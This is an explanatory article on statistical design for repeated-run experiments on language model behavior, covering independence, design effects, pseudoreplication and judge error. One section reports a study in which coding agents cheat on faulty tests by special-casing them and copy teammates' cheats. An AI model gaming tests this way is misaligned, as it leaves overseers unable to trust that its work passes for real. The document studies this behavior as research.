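# Statistical design and independence assumptions in repeated-run experiments on language model behavior

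## Repeated-run experiments and the independence assumption

A repeated-run experiment measures how often a language model behaves in a certain way. Researchers send the same prompts to the model many times under two or more settings, score every answer for the behavior (a refusal, say, or flattery of the user), and compare the frequencies. They repeat each prompt because the model's answers can vary, so one answer is weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs. They usually calculate the error bar on each frequency as if the answers were coin tosses. This assumes that all the answers come from one fixed probability distribution and that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about another. Either assumption can fail on a shared commercial server, sometimes without leaving any trace in the data.

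### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next step starts from the longer text.

The temperature setting controls how a model converts token scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at T = 1 the first token begins a refusal with probability 0.30 and a compliant answer with probability 0.70. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the probability of refusal drops to about 0.155. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, and the refusals disappear.

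Temperature partly determines what is being measured, so lowering it is a bad way to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it for this reason and because it may only shift variance from within questions to between them. If the model's chance of success on a true/false test varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions, then at temperature zero every chance rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated answers can average out only the randomness within a question, so they would not reduce this added variance.

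Researchers can't set the temperature on many current models. Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that this model ignores the setting. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter and got a normal answer with no error message. A paper can therefore report "temperature 0" in good faith when the model ran at its provider's default. Defaults also differ a lot. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent no sampling settings and compared pairs of replies to the same request. For GPT-5.6 sol, 23.3% of the pairs matched byte for byte, compared with under 0.7% for seven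 of the other eight models.

Variation between runs can come from the server as well as from sampling. A request goes to an endpoint, which is an address and a model name, plus whatever software and hardware handles requests there. The provider chooses the machines and the numerical precision, and processes the request alongside those of other customers, which can itself alter the output slightly. "Server state" means all of these conditions at a given moment. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and environment, along with sampling, among the causes of run-to-run variability.

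### What the experiment counts

A run is one complete execution of the model on one scenario under one condition, and it produces one scored outcome. The scenario is the prompt or task situation in which the behavior can occur. The condition is the setting being compared, such as one of two system prompts (the standing instructions that precede the user's message). The behavior rate is the share of runs in which the behavior occurs. A session is a set of runs made close together in time on one endpoint, so they may share server state.

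Jordan's study, a typical current example, tested whether a model grants a request more readily after refusing a larger version of it. It used nine models and 60 scenarios, with ten runs of each scenario per condition. Compliance by Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals by giving 141 biology prompts to 19 models, five times each at temperature 0.7. It also tested four alternative system prompts on 36 of those prompts with five models. Refusal rates varied across system prompts by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others.

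Suppose a team wants to know whether system prompt B makes a model refuse more often than system prompt A. It writes 40 scenarios and runs each one 25 times under each prompt, for 1,000 runs per condition and 2,000 in all. The refusal rate is about 30%.

If the runs behave like independent coin tosses, the standard error of one condition's rate is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval is the estimate ±2.8 points. The difference between the two conditions has a standard error of 2.05 points, so a gap of a little over 4 points would be statistically significant. Most of the problems that can arise make these figures too small.

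### Correlation and the effective number of runs

Write s² for the variance of a single outcome. For a yes-or-no behavior with rate p, s² = p(1 − p). The mean of n independent runs has variance

s²/n.

Now let every pair of runs have the same correlation r. The variance of the sum gains n(n − 1) cross terms, each equal to r·s², and the variance of the mean becomes

(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

Because r is multiplied by n − 1, even a small correlation matters when n is large. With r = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the bracket equals 10.99, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 1,000/10.99, or about 91, independent ones. In the example, the standard error grows from 1.45 points to 4.80. Adding more runs of the same sort barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. Another 9,000 runs would raise it from 91 to 99.

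By the same formula, a large correlation substantially reduces the effective sample size even when n is small. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

Often runs correlate only within groups, and n in the bracket is then the group size. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from Gemini models to 350 prompts under three system-prompt conditions, or about 25 responses per prompt. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.17, a value chosen purely for illustration, the 8,830 responses would carry only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Correlation can also occur mainly between runs that are close together in time. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) treats correlation between consecutive requests as a threat to independence and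 checks for it by modeling each rating as a function of the previous one.

The sampler makes a fresh random draw for every token, so any correlation between runs comes from the circumstances they share. If the scenario and server state are fixed, two runs may well be independent, each refusing with the same probability p regardless of the other's outcome. But p differs between scenarios and may differ between server states. When these vary, two runs that share a scenario or a state tend to agree, because a high p raises the chance of refusal for both. The resulting correlation is the variance of p across the shared circumstances divided by the total variance s².

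With an average refusal rate of 30%, r = 0.01 corresponds to a rate that varies between server states with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. For example, half the sessions might run at 25.4% and half at 34.6%. A team that makes all 1,000 runs of a condition in one session gets a fairly precise estimate of one of those rates and has no way of knowing about the other. If the session runs at 34.6%, its outcomes look exactly like independent runs that each have a 34.6% chance of refusal.

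It is easy to miss this by thinking only about what the model can see. Akimitsu ran 38 models on 240 versions of economics problems, five times each, and argues that the results can be read as independent draws because every request is stateless: no earlier question or answer carries over into it. That does rule out one kind of link, and an important one. It doesn't rule out two requests reaching the same host on the same afternoon, and Akimitsu notes elsewhere in the paper that some hosts behind the gateway serve models at reduced numerical precision, which changes their behavior. (The paper's main result survives, since its standard errors allow for correlation among all answers from one model and among all answers to one problem.)

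Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, rightly argues that researchers need to justify treating requests as independent, because requests can share caches and serving routes. Collecting many responses doesn't justify that assumption. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, are frank about how hard independence is to justify. Their analysis of 15,840 runs on coding problems assumes that runs are independent given the problem. They acknowledge that caching or a drifting server would violate this assumption, and that their checks could not detect dependence that stayed constant across runs.

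### Which rate the experiment estimates

Whether the variation between scenarios belongs in the error bar depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. The team in the example could be estimating the refusal rate on these 40 scenarios or the rate on new scenarios like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider universe of similar questions. Miller's formulas estimate the second kind of quantity and assume the questions are a random sample from a larger, unseen population.

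The point estimate can be 30% on both readings even though the uncertainty differs greatly. Suppose the model always refuses in 12 of the 40 scenarios and never refuses in the other 28. Repeating the experiment on the same scenarios would give 30% every time, so the sampling error for these scenarios is zero. For new scenarios, the team has in effect 40 observations, and the standard error is about 7.2 points. The naive standard error of 1.45 points is therefore too large for the same scenarios and too small for new ones. It would be right on both readings only if every scenario had the same 30% refusal rate, which nobody should expect.

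The same pattern appears in real data, but it is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared the naive interval, which pools all runs, with the correct interval for each interpretation. At the median across models, the naive interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

A conclusion like "prompt B makes the model refuse more" is nearly always meant to apply to new scenarios. To support that reading, researchers need a wider interval and must also define the new scenarios. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a coding site, and they concede that treating these as a random sample of anything is an idealization. Jordan's 60 scenarios all follow one template, and each was included only if Claude Opus 5 had refused it at least once in screening. Jordan claims nothing beyond that family of requests. A team that writes 40 scenarios by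 hand faces much the same limitation.

The same choice arises with server states. If the claim concerns only one endpoint during one afternoon, which would interest few people, the server state that afternoon is part of the conditions, and differences between sessions don't matter. For a claim about the service that users will get next month, one session is a sample of size one.

### Dependence, a changing distribution, and confounding

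People often use "the runs weren't independent" to describe three different faults. Each harms an experiment in a different way, and a single cause can produce any of them, depending on when the runs take place. Suppose in the invented example that the two system prompts have no effect on refusals, but something on the provider's side moves the refusal rate for both between 27% and 33%.

In the first case, the rate flips between those values from session to session, with no trend, and the team picks its sessions at random. The rate then has an average of 30%, and the estimate is unbiased, but its error bar is too small. If all 1,000 runs of a condition fall in one session, the true standard error is 3.3 points, while the formula that assumes independent runs gives 1.45. With enough sessions, a calculation that groups runs by session can account for this dependence.

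Suppose instead that the provider updates its software on Monday night and the rate rises permanently from 27% to 33%. A team that splits its runs evenly between Monday and Tuesday reports 30%, a rate the model had on neither day. With three quarters of the runs on Monday, it would have reported 28.5%. Because the distribution changed during the study, there is no single rate for the average to converge on, and the result depends on how the runs were split between the two days. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) makes this argument about repeated queries in general, and reports that the average score of a fixed version of GPT-4o varied with the time of day and the day of the week. Requesting a snapshot (a dated model version under a fixed name) does not rule out such changes, since a provider can alter the serving software or the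 routing without renaming the model, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out. The comparison between prompts may still be sound, provided that both prompts had the same share of their runs on each day.

Suppose the team runs all of prompt A on Monday and all of prompt B on Tuesday. It finds refusal rates of 27% and 33%, a difference of 6 points with a naive standard error of 2.05 and a p-value of about 0.003, and wrongly concludes that prompt B causes refusals. This is confounding, because something else changed at the same time as the prompt. The conclusion would be false even if the runs within each day were independent and each day's rate were stable. More runs on the same schedule would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. No later analysis of the outcomes can fix the problem, because every run with prompt B also took place after the update.

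## What counts as one independent observation

The team that ran prompt A on Monday and prompt B on Tuesday collected 2,000 outcomes, but it assigned prompts to whole days, so it has a sample of only one day per condition for judging the prompt's effect. An experimental unit is the thing to which an experimenter separately assigns a condition, and the sample size is the number of those units. Pseudoreplication means counting several measurements of one unit as several units. The ecologist Hurlbert's definition, quoted in *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, covers both experiments that never repeat the treatment and experiments whose repeats are not independent.

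The mistake is common in biology. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, point out that weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each yields ten numbers but can't show whether male mice have heavier brains. They checked 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring, where the unit is the treated parent or its litter. Only 22% counted correctly, 46% pseudoreplicated, and the rest gave too little detail to tell.

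Lazic and colleagues also distinguish the unit that receives the treatment from the unit the conclusion is about, and repeated-run experiments require the same distinction. Suppose the team randomly assigns prompt A or B to each request. Each run is then an experimental unit, so the team has 2,000 of them, but a conclusion about new scenarios still rests on only 40 scenarios.

Random assignment alone is not enough. The experimenter must also apply the treatment to each unit independently, and the units must not influence each other. If either of these two conditions fails, the usual remedy is to count the groups that contain the units, such as cages instead of mice.

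### Repeated samples of one prompt

Researchers disagree about whether repeated answers to one prompt are independent. Akimitsu treated them as independent because each request starts afresh. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, holds that they are not independent trials, even at high temperature, because every answer samples the same distribution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) never treats single generations as independent, since answers to one prompt share its topic and difficulty. It estimates that counting each row of data as an independent observation would inflate the sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

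Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that fresh completions of one prompt may be *conditionally* independent draws from the model's output distribution without being independent in the way that answers from different people are.

Whether two runs are independent can depend on whether you know which prompt was used. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. Someone picks one of the two at random and runs it twice without telling you which it is. If the first run is a refusal, it probably came from the 50% prompt. You should then raise your estimate of the chance of a refusal on the second run from 30% to 43%, so the runs are dependent. If you know from the start that it is the 50% prompt, your estimate stays at 50% after the first refusal, and the runs are independent even though the model is the same.

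Most of the disagreement disappears once everyone specifies that runs are independent "given this model and this prompt". That condition must also fix the server state, and the runs are not independent if some layer of software returns a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Milička's stated reason is mistaken, since tosses of one coin also come from a single distribution and are independent. His advice to vary the prompts is still good for anyone who wants to describe the model rather than one prompt, because a thousand runs of one prompt are a thousand observations of the model's behavior on that prompt but only one observation of its behavior on prompts of that kind.

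It's easy to confuse the number of rows with the number of independent observations. The persona-subspace paper, which is stricter about this than most, discloses that one of its analyses uses 195 rows from only 75 distinct groups of prompts.

### Personas as participants

Many researchers prompt a model to answer as different people, for example a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and treat each answer as if it came from a separate survey respondent. The same weights produce every answer, so the answers can share the model's errors about groups such as nurses or Ohioans. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term pseudoreplication for analyzing a model's responses as if they came from independent participants.

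One symptom is that the simulated people are too alike. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes several studies in which simulated samples varied too little and reduced social groups to caricatures. Low variance shrinks the error bars further, so the data look most precise where the simulation is worst. Lin also cites a case in which researchers put the variance of simulated answers into a standard formula and got a sample size far too small for a study of real people.

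Adding more personas doesn't fix this. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but a model's simulated people answer yes 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is narrow but excludes the true 40%, and further answers only narrow it around 60%.

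Their remedy uses questions that real people have already answered. For each possible number of simulated answers k, they compute a slightly widened interval for every question and check how often it misses the human average. They choose the largest k for which, at that k and every smaller one, the share of questions missed stays below a set limit (2.5% for a 95% interval). For yes-or-no questions, they interpret this k as the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's, which could be far smaller than the number of simulated personas.

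Without human data of this sort, a persona is a kind of prompt. A study with 500 personas can support a claim about how this model responds to personas written in this way, but for a claim about people its sample size is zero.

### Scenarios filled from one template

Researchers who need thousands of scenarios often write a few templates with blanks and use a program to fill them in. All items from the same template then share its wording, its plot and any accidental cue that tips the model toward one answer.

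Bao and Srikumar (2026) handled this well in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, a study of temporal illusions, in which context makes one stretch of time feel longer than another of equal length. A model reads two short stories, such as one about an evening of chores and one about an evening watching a ceiling fan, and picks the one that felt longer. The benchmark has 6,684 such pairs covering five illusions, all from 115 templates, for an average of 58 pairs per template. If answers within a template had a correlation of 0.1 (a made-up value), the 6,684 pairs would count as about 1,000 independent ones under the formula for correlated runs.

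For the 14 models they tested, Bao and Srikumar clustered standard errors by template to allow for correlation between answers within a template, and applied a small-sample correction for illusions with few templates. They also gave 60 people 25 questions each from a hand-edited set of 250 pairs. To compare people with language models, they used a statistical model with separate effects for each person, each template and each combination of language model and template. On average, the language models chose the answer predicted by the psychology literature 17 percentage points more often than people did, with a 95% interval of 12 to 21.

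These error bars support a claim about new templates written in the same manner, not just about new names in the existing templates. Items from different templates can still contain the same phrase or activity, because the blanks are filled from common lists, some as short as three entries. A filter on paraphrase length also kept about 95% of the short items but only 39% of the long ones, removing seven long templates altogether, so the full set is mostly evidence about short stories.

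Jordan's 60 scenarios are all built on one template, so by the same reasoning they are a sample of one template. Clustering can't help here, because one template isn't enough to estimate how much templates differ.

### Several answers in one conversation

A researcher can save money by putting 40 questions into one prompt or asking them one after another in the same chat, but the model then produces each answer with the earlier questions and answers in its context. An early refusal can make later refusals more likely, and a model that has described itself as cautious may give later answers that fit that description. Lin compares this to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, producing 40 observations clustered within one participant. Twenty-five such conversations give 1,000 answers but only 25 independent units.

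Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much earlier events in a conversation affect later behavior. The experiments tested whether coding agents, which are models that use tools to write and test programs, would cheat to pass a faulty test. Some agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat while working on one problem, then got a new problem in the same conversation with no teammate's work in view. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat earlier. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's written notes, and the gap shrank to 7 points (39% against 32%).

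Starting a new conversation for each question removes the link between answers given in the same conversation. If the study is about conversations themselves, each whole conversation counts as one observation. The result then applies to conversations that follow the same script, including the order of the questions.

### Agents that see each other's work

When agents read each other's output, one agent's outcome becomes part of another's input. Statisticians call this interference. Starting each agent in a fresh conversation doesn't prevent it, because the agents still influence each other through shared files and messages.

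Vaid's study is a useful test because it includes experiments both with and without interference. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or cheat. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. It counts each live model session as one agent and counts it again in every round. Nearly half of the total (9,167) comes from one experiment with 12 networks.

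The main text does not specify the unit of randomization. The unit of analysis is the agent, since the tests compare agents across conditions, separately for each problem and then combined. Whether the agent is the right unit of analysis depends on the experiment.

In most of Vaid's experiments, each agent counts as one independent observation. Vaid planted a fixed record of teammates' work and changed one feature of it, typically with 14 problems and six agents per problem in each condition. The agents saw this record but never saw each other, so no agent could affect another's result. In one experiment, with 168 agents per condition, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record labeled accepted. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%. That is solid evidence for these problems and this record. But all the agents who see a record see the same cheat, and the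 choice of cheat matters a lot. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84.

In the network experiment, each network had 256 positions: one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live agents, who saw the code of six neighbors over several rounds. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings. After three rounds, 12% of live agents cheated in the networks with warnings and 30% in those without. Vaid gives 764 agents for each figure, which is four networks of 191. Cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor, as the experiment was designed to study, so the right comparison is four networks against four. The 30% would have a margin of error of about 3 points only if the agents were independent. Even if every network with warnings had less cheating than every network without them, a permutation test that reshuffles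 the eight networks between the two conditions could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/70, or 0.029.

Warnings probably do reduce cheating, since a planted-record experiment without interference found the same effect (18 of 84 agents cheated after a warning, compared with 54 of 84 without one). The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks is weaker, because the networks worked on only two problems. Cheating spread on one problem, while all 3,055 counted agents followed the rule on the other. Those 3,055 agents came from four networks over four rounds on the same problem. For estimating how often cheating spreads on new problems, they count as one observation, and the 6,112 agents counted on the other problem count as a second.

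The widely quoted comparison between agents with a cheating neighbor (44% cheated) and agents without one (2%) has another weakness. Only the planted cheater's neighbors were assigned a cheating neighbor. Other agents were more likely to have one where cheating was already common.

A claim about AI agents in general would also need many models. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 luna. When Vaid repeated the key conditions on other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

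### One fine-tuned checkpoint per condition

Suppose a team wants to know whether fine-tuning on flattering dialogues makes a model refuse less. It trains one copy of the model on flattering text and another on neutral text, then runs each copy 10,000 times. The team assigned training data to copies rather than to individual runs, so it has one independent observation per condition.

A random seed sets the order of the training examples and often some of the starting weights, so the same recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different model. A model with its weights saved is called a checkpoint, and all 10,000 runs of a checkpoint share the effects of its seed. They also share any training mistake, such as a mislabeled file, just as every animal in a cage gets the wrong dose if someone puts too much of a drug in the water bottle.

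If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points (again a made-up figure), the difference between two single checkpoints has a standard error of at least 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, however many times the team runs them. With five seeds per condition, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. With only one checkpoint per condition, the team cannot even estimate the standard deviation between seeds. Lazic and colleagues describe the same problem in a comparison of one inbred strain of mice with one outbred strain. The strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding, and no statistical model can correct for that afterwards.

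This isn't a problem when the study is about the checkpoint itself. Someone choosing between two commercial models needs to know how those specific weights behave, not how retrained versions would. It becomes a problem when researchers attribute the difference to a training method. Lin advises treating comparisons with fewer than about five independent models as descriptions of those models, and that seems right for checkpoints too.

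### One judge for every run

In many experiments a language model reads each answer and decides whether the behavior occurred. Researchers often run this judge several times as a precaution. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the spread of ratings for each item when repeated runs of a judge disagree. The spread reveals the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If the judge mistakes every apology for a refusal, all its runs will agree on the wrong label. Adding different judges helps less than one might hope. The nine judges discussed earlier provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

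Suppose the judge catches a share *a* of real refusals and wrongly flags a share *b* of the other answers. With a true refusal rate p, the measured rate is

ap + b(1 − p).

If *a* and *b* are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (a − b). A decent judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.02 would measure a true 10-point difference as 9.3 points, which is tolerable.

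A judge whose errors depend on the condition can create a false difference between conditions. In the running example, suppose both system prompts give a true refusal rate of 30%, but prompt B makes the model more apologetic, which raises *b* from 0.02 under A to 0.08 under B. The measured rates are then 29.9% and 34.1%. The team sees a gap of 4.2 points, just over two naive standard errors, even though the true rates are equal. More runs would make the false result more convincing. Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't help either, because the apologies are in the text it reads.

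Vaid's scoring shows how large such errors can be and how to find them. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models that did not know the condition checked every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. They confirmed only 78% of the flags in the first experiment, but at least 99.4% in the next six, after Vaid revised the program. Because these models all worked from one written definition, a mistake in how they applied it would affect all of those experiments.

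Using the judge leaves the number of runs and scenarios unchanged, but they are evidence only of how often this judge flags a refusal. To measure how often the model refuses, the team needs to have people score a random sample of answers from each condition, including answers the judge did not flag, and estimate *a* and *b* separately for each condition.

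## How variance divides between scenarios and repeated runs

For a claim about new scenarios, the 1,000 runs of each system prompt in the running example are equivalent to between 40 and 1,000 independent runs, depending on how much the refusal rate varies between scenarios.

### Deriving the variance of a behavior rate

Let p be the true refusal rate in one scenario, meaning the share of runs that would end in refusal if the scenario were repeated indefinitely. Suppose the scenarios are a random sample from a population in which p has mean μ and variance B. The team runs each of N scenarios R times and records p̂, the observed share of refusals, for each scenario.

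If the runs are independent once the scenario is fixed, p̂ varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/R. Write W for the average of p(1 − p) over the population. For a randomly chosen scenario, the variance of p̂ is the variance of the true rate plus the average variance around it:

Var(p̂) = B + W/R.

The behavior rate is the average of N independent values of p̂, so its variance is

(B + W/R)/N.

With one run per scenario, the total variance B + W equals μ(1 − μ), because B is the mean of p² minus μ², and W is μ minus the mean of p². The overall rate μ therefore determines the total, and the spread of the scenario rates p determines how the total divides between B and W.

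A 30% refusal rate gives a total variance of 0.21. Suppose B = 0.126 and W = 0.084. This would happen, for example, if 8 of the 40 scenarios always produced a refusal, 7 never did, and the other 25 did so in 16% of runs. The variance of the refusal rate is then (0.126 + 0.084/25)/40 = 0.00323, and the standard error is 5.7 points, compared with 1.45 points from the formula for independent runs.

### Estimating B and W

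Nobody observes p directly, so the team has to estimate both components from the observed rates. Zhou and colleagues use these estimators:

Ŵ = the average over scenarios of [R/(R − 1)] · p̂(1 − p̂)

B̂ = s² − Ŵ/R, where s² is the sample variance of the N observed rates.

Both contain a correction for the small number of runs. If a scenario with a true rate of 50% is run twice, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0 when the runs agree and 0.25 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.125, which is half the true p(1 − p) of 0.25. Multiplying by R/(R − 1), which is 2 here, corrects this bias.

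The subtraction in B̂ matters even more. If all scenarios had a true rate of 30%, five runs of each would still produce observed rates with a variance of 0.21/5, or 0.042. Without the subtraction, this noise would be counted as real variation between scenarios, and adding scenarios wouldn't remove it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested the equivalent correction on differences between two models on a mathematics benchmark, with five answers per question. Leaving it out gave an error of about 70% in the between-question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

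Estimating the variance between scenarios (B) separately from the variance between runs of the same scenario (W) requires at least two runs per scenario. With only one run per scenario, we can estimate their sum but not how it divides between them.

### Intraclass correlation and design effect

As with any shared circumstance, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is the variance of p divided by the total variance. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation:

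ρ = B/(B + W),

which is 0.126/0.21 = 0.6 in the example.

The design effect is the true variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent runs would give. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which people from one neighborhood resemble each other. Here it is (B + W/R)/N divided by (B + W)/(NR), which simplifies to

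1 + (R − 1)ρ.

This is the bracketed term from the general formula for correlated runs, with the scenario as the group. In the example it equals 1 + 24 × 0.6 = 15.4. The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much precision as 65 independent runs, and the standard error is √15.4, or about 3.9, times what it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

### The limit on what repetition can gain

R divides only W, so as R grows, the variance falls toward B/N but never below it. More runs of a scenario improve the estimate of that scenario's rate, but they give no information about scenarios the team didn't write.

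The most that repetition can do is to reduce the variance from (B + W)/N, with one run per scenario, to B/N. The ratio of the two is

1 + W/B,

which is also 1/ρ. For the example it is 1.67, so unlimited runs of a scenario are worth at most 1.67 independent runs. Standard errors shrink by the square root, so the gain in precision can't exceed 23%.

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the example with 40 scenarios.

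| Runs per scenario | For new scenarios | For these 40 scenarios | Formula for independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 | 4.58 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 6.48 | 3.24 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 5.97 | 2.05 | 3.24 |
| 25 | 5.69 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Unlimited | 5.61 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 5 to 25 runs per scenario takes 800 extra runs and lowers the standard error of the estimate for new scenarios by about 0.3 points. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs each, would lower it to 2.7 points, though the best way to divide a budget also depends on the cost of writing new scenarios.

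The limit would be higher if more scenarios had middling rates. In Miller's example of rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, B = 1/12 and W = 1/6, so the limit is 3. Two runs per question reduce the variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. The largest possible reduction is two thirds.

### The interval for each estimand

If a claim covers only these 40 scenarios, B does not contribute to the variance of the rate, which is then W/(NR). In the example, the 95% interval is 30% ± 1.8 points for these scenarios and 30% ± 11.1 points for new ones. The pooled interval, which treats all 1,000 runs as independent, is 30% ± 2.8 points.

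Wang accepts the narrower interval when the particular questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. He criticizes benchmark reports that use it to support claims about a model's general ability. The usual method for calculating it, running the whole benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores, also uses the data inefficiently. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that method's estimate of the run-to-run variance was about 500 times more variable than one calculated question by question.

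The ± 11.1 points apply to the refusal rate under one system prompt. The difference in refusal rate between two prompts can be estimated much more precisely if both are tested on the same scenarios, because scenarios that produce many refusals under one prompt tend to produce many under the other.

### A measurement on coding problems

Zhou and colleagues provide the most complete published measurement of the split. They gave 16 models the 100 most recent free problems on the coding site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs per version. They used the site's judge to check whether each program passed. They excluded one problem because a provider returned nothing for it, leaving 99.

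The paper's summary figures exclude two models whose settings differed from the rest. For the remaining 14, under the more detailed prompt, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74 and the median limit was 1.34. Unlimited repeated runs could therefore narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model where repetition helps most. The median limit was similar under the shorter prompt, at 1.29.

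Three of the models show the range. The last three columns give full widths of 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Model | B | W | ρ | Limit | Pooled | New problems | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.59 | 1.71 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.177 | 0.057 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.218 | 0.011 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

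At the median, the pooled interval is 2.05 times too narrow for new problems. The design effect accounts for this, since it implies a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99. In simulations based on these three models, pooled intervals labeled 95% contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

To compare models, the researchers used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew 99 problems with replacement from the original 99, using the same draw for every model, then drew runs within each problem and checked how often the ranking changed. Of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard, 12 remained unresolved at the 95% level. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, scored 59.6% and 59.0%. The paper says that leaderboards "collapse" under correct intervals, which is a bit strong. Neighbors are by construction the hardest pairs to separate, and the top model (86.7%) is clearly distinguishable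 from the bottom one (30.9%). Still, most models could plausibly move by a place or more.

Three caveats apply to these numbers. The first is that nearly all models ran at temperature 0.3, and lowering the temperature can shift variance from W to B. Wang saw this shift on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for most of the variance at temperature 0.2, and run-to-run noise accounted for most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. He also found that success rates across questions roughly follow a U-shaped distribution for which B and W are equal. That would mean a correlation of 0.5 and a limit of 2, so repetition probably helps more at ordinary temperatures than Zhou and colleagues found.

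On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so repetition had little run-to-run variation to average out. Repetition could help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

The third limit is the untested assumption that runs are independent given the problem. The five runs went to the provider as separate requests in one batch job, and the order in which they were processed is unknown. Pass rates by run number differed by at most 1.4 points. If a cache returned one stored answer five times, W would be near zero and the correlation near 1, as they would be for a perfectly consistent model. Only Qwen-Turbo's results came close to that pattern.

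Despite these limits, a pilot with two or three runs per scenario is still a practical way to estimate the variance components and decide whether more repetition is worthwhile. Pilots of this size estimated the correlation on a separate half of the problems with an average error of about 0.1.

### Agent tasks

W might be larger for agents, because an agent takes many steps and one early difference can change the rest of the attempt. The evidence partly supports this.

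*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran most models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the correlations for eight models or setups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks in three levels of difficulty, the correlations were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search, and 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 for GPT-4o. The limit therefore ranged from about 1.3 to 3.3.

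Their estimator of B omits the subtraction that corrects for having few runs. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's estimated correlation falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but the missing subtraction would by itself produce a decline of roughly that size. The error is negligible with 64 runs.

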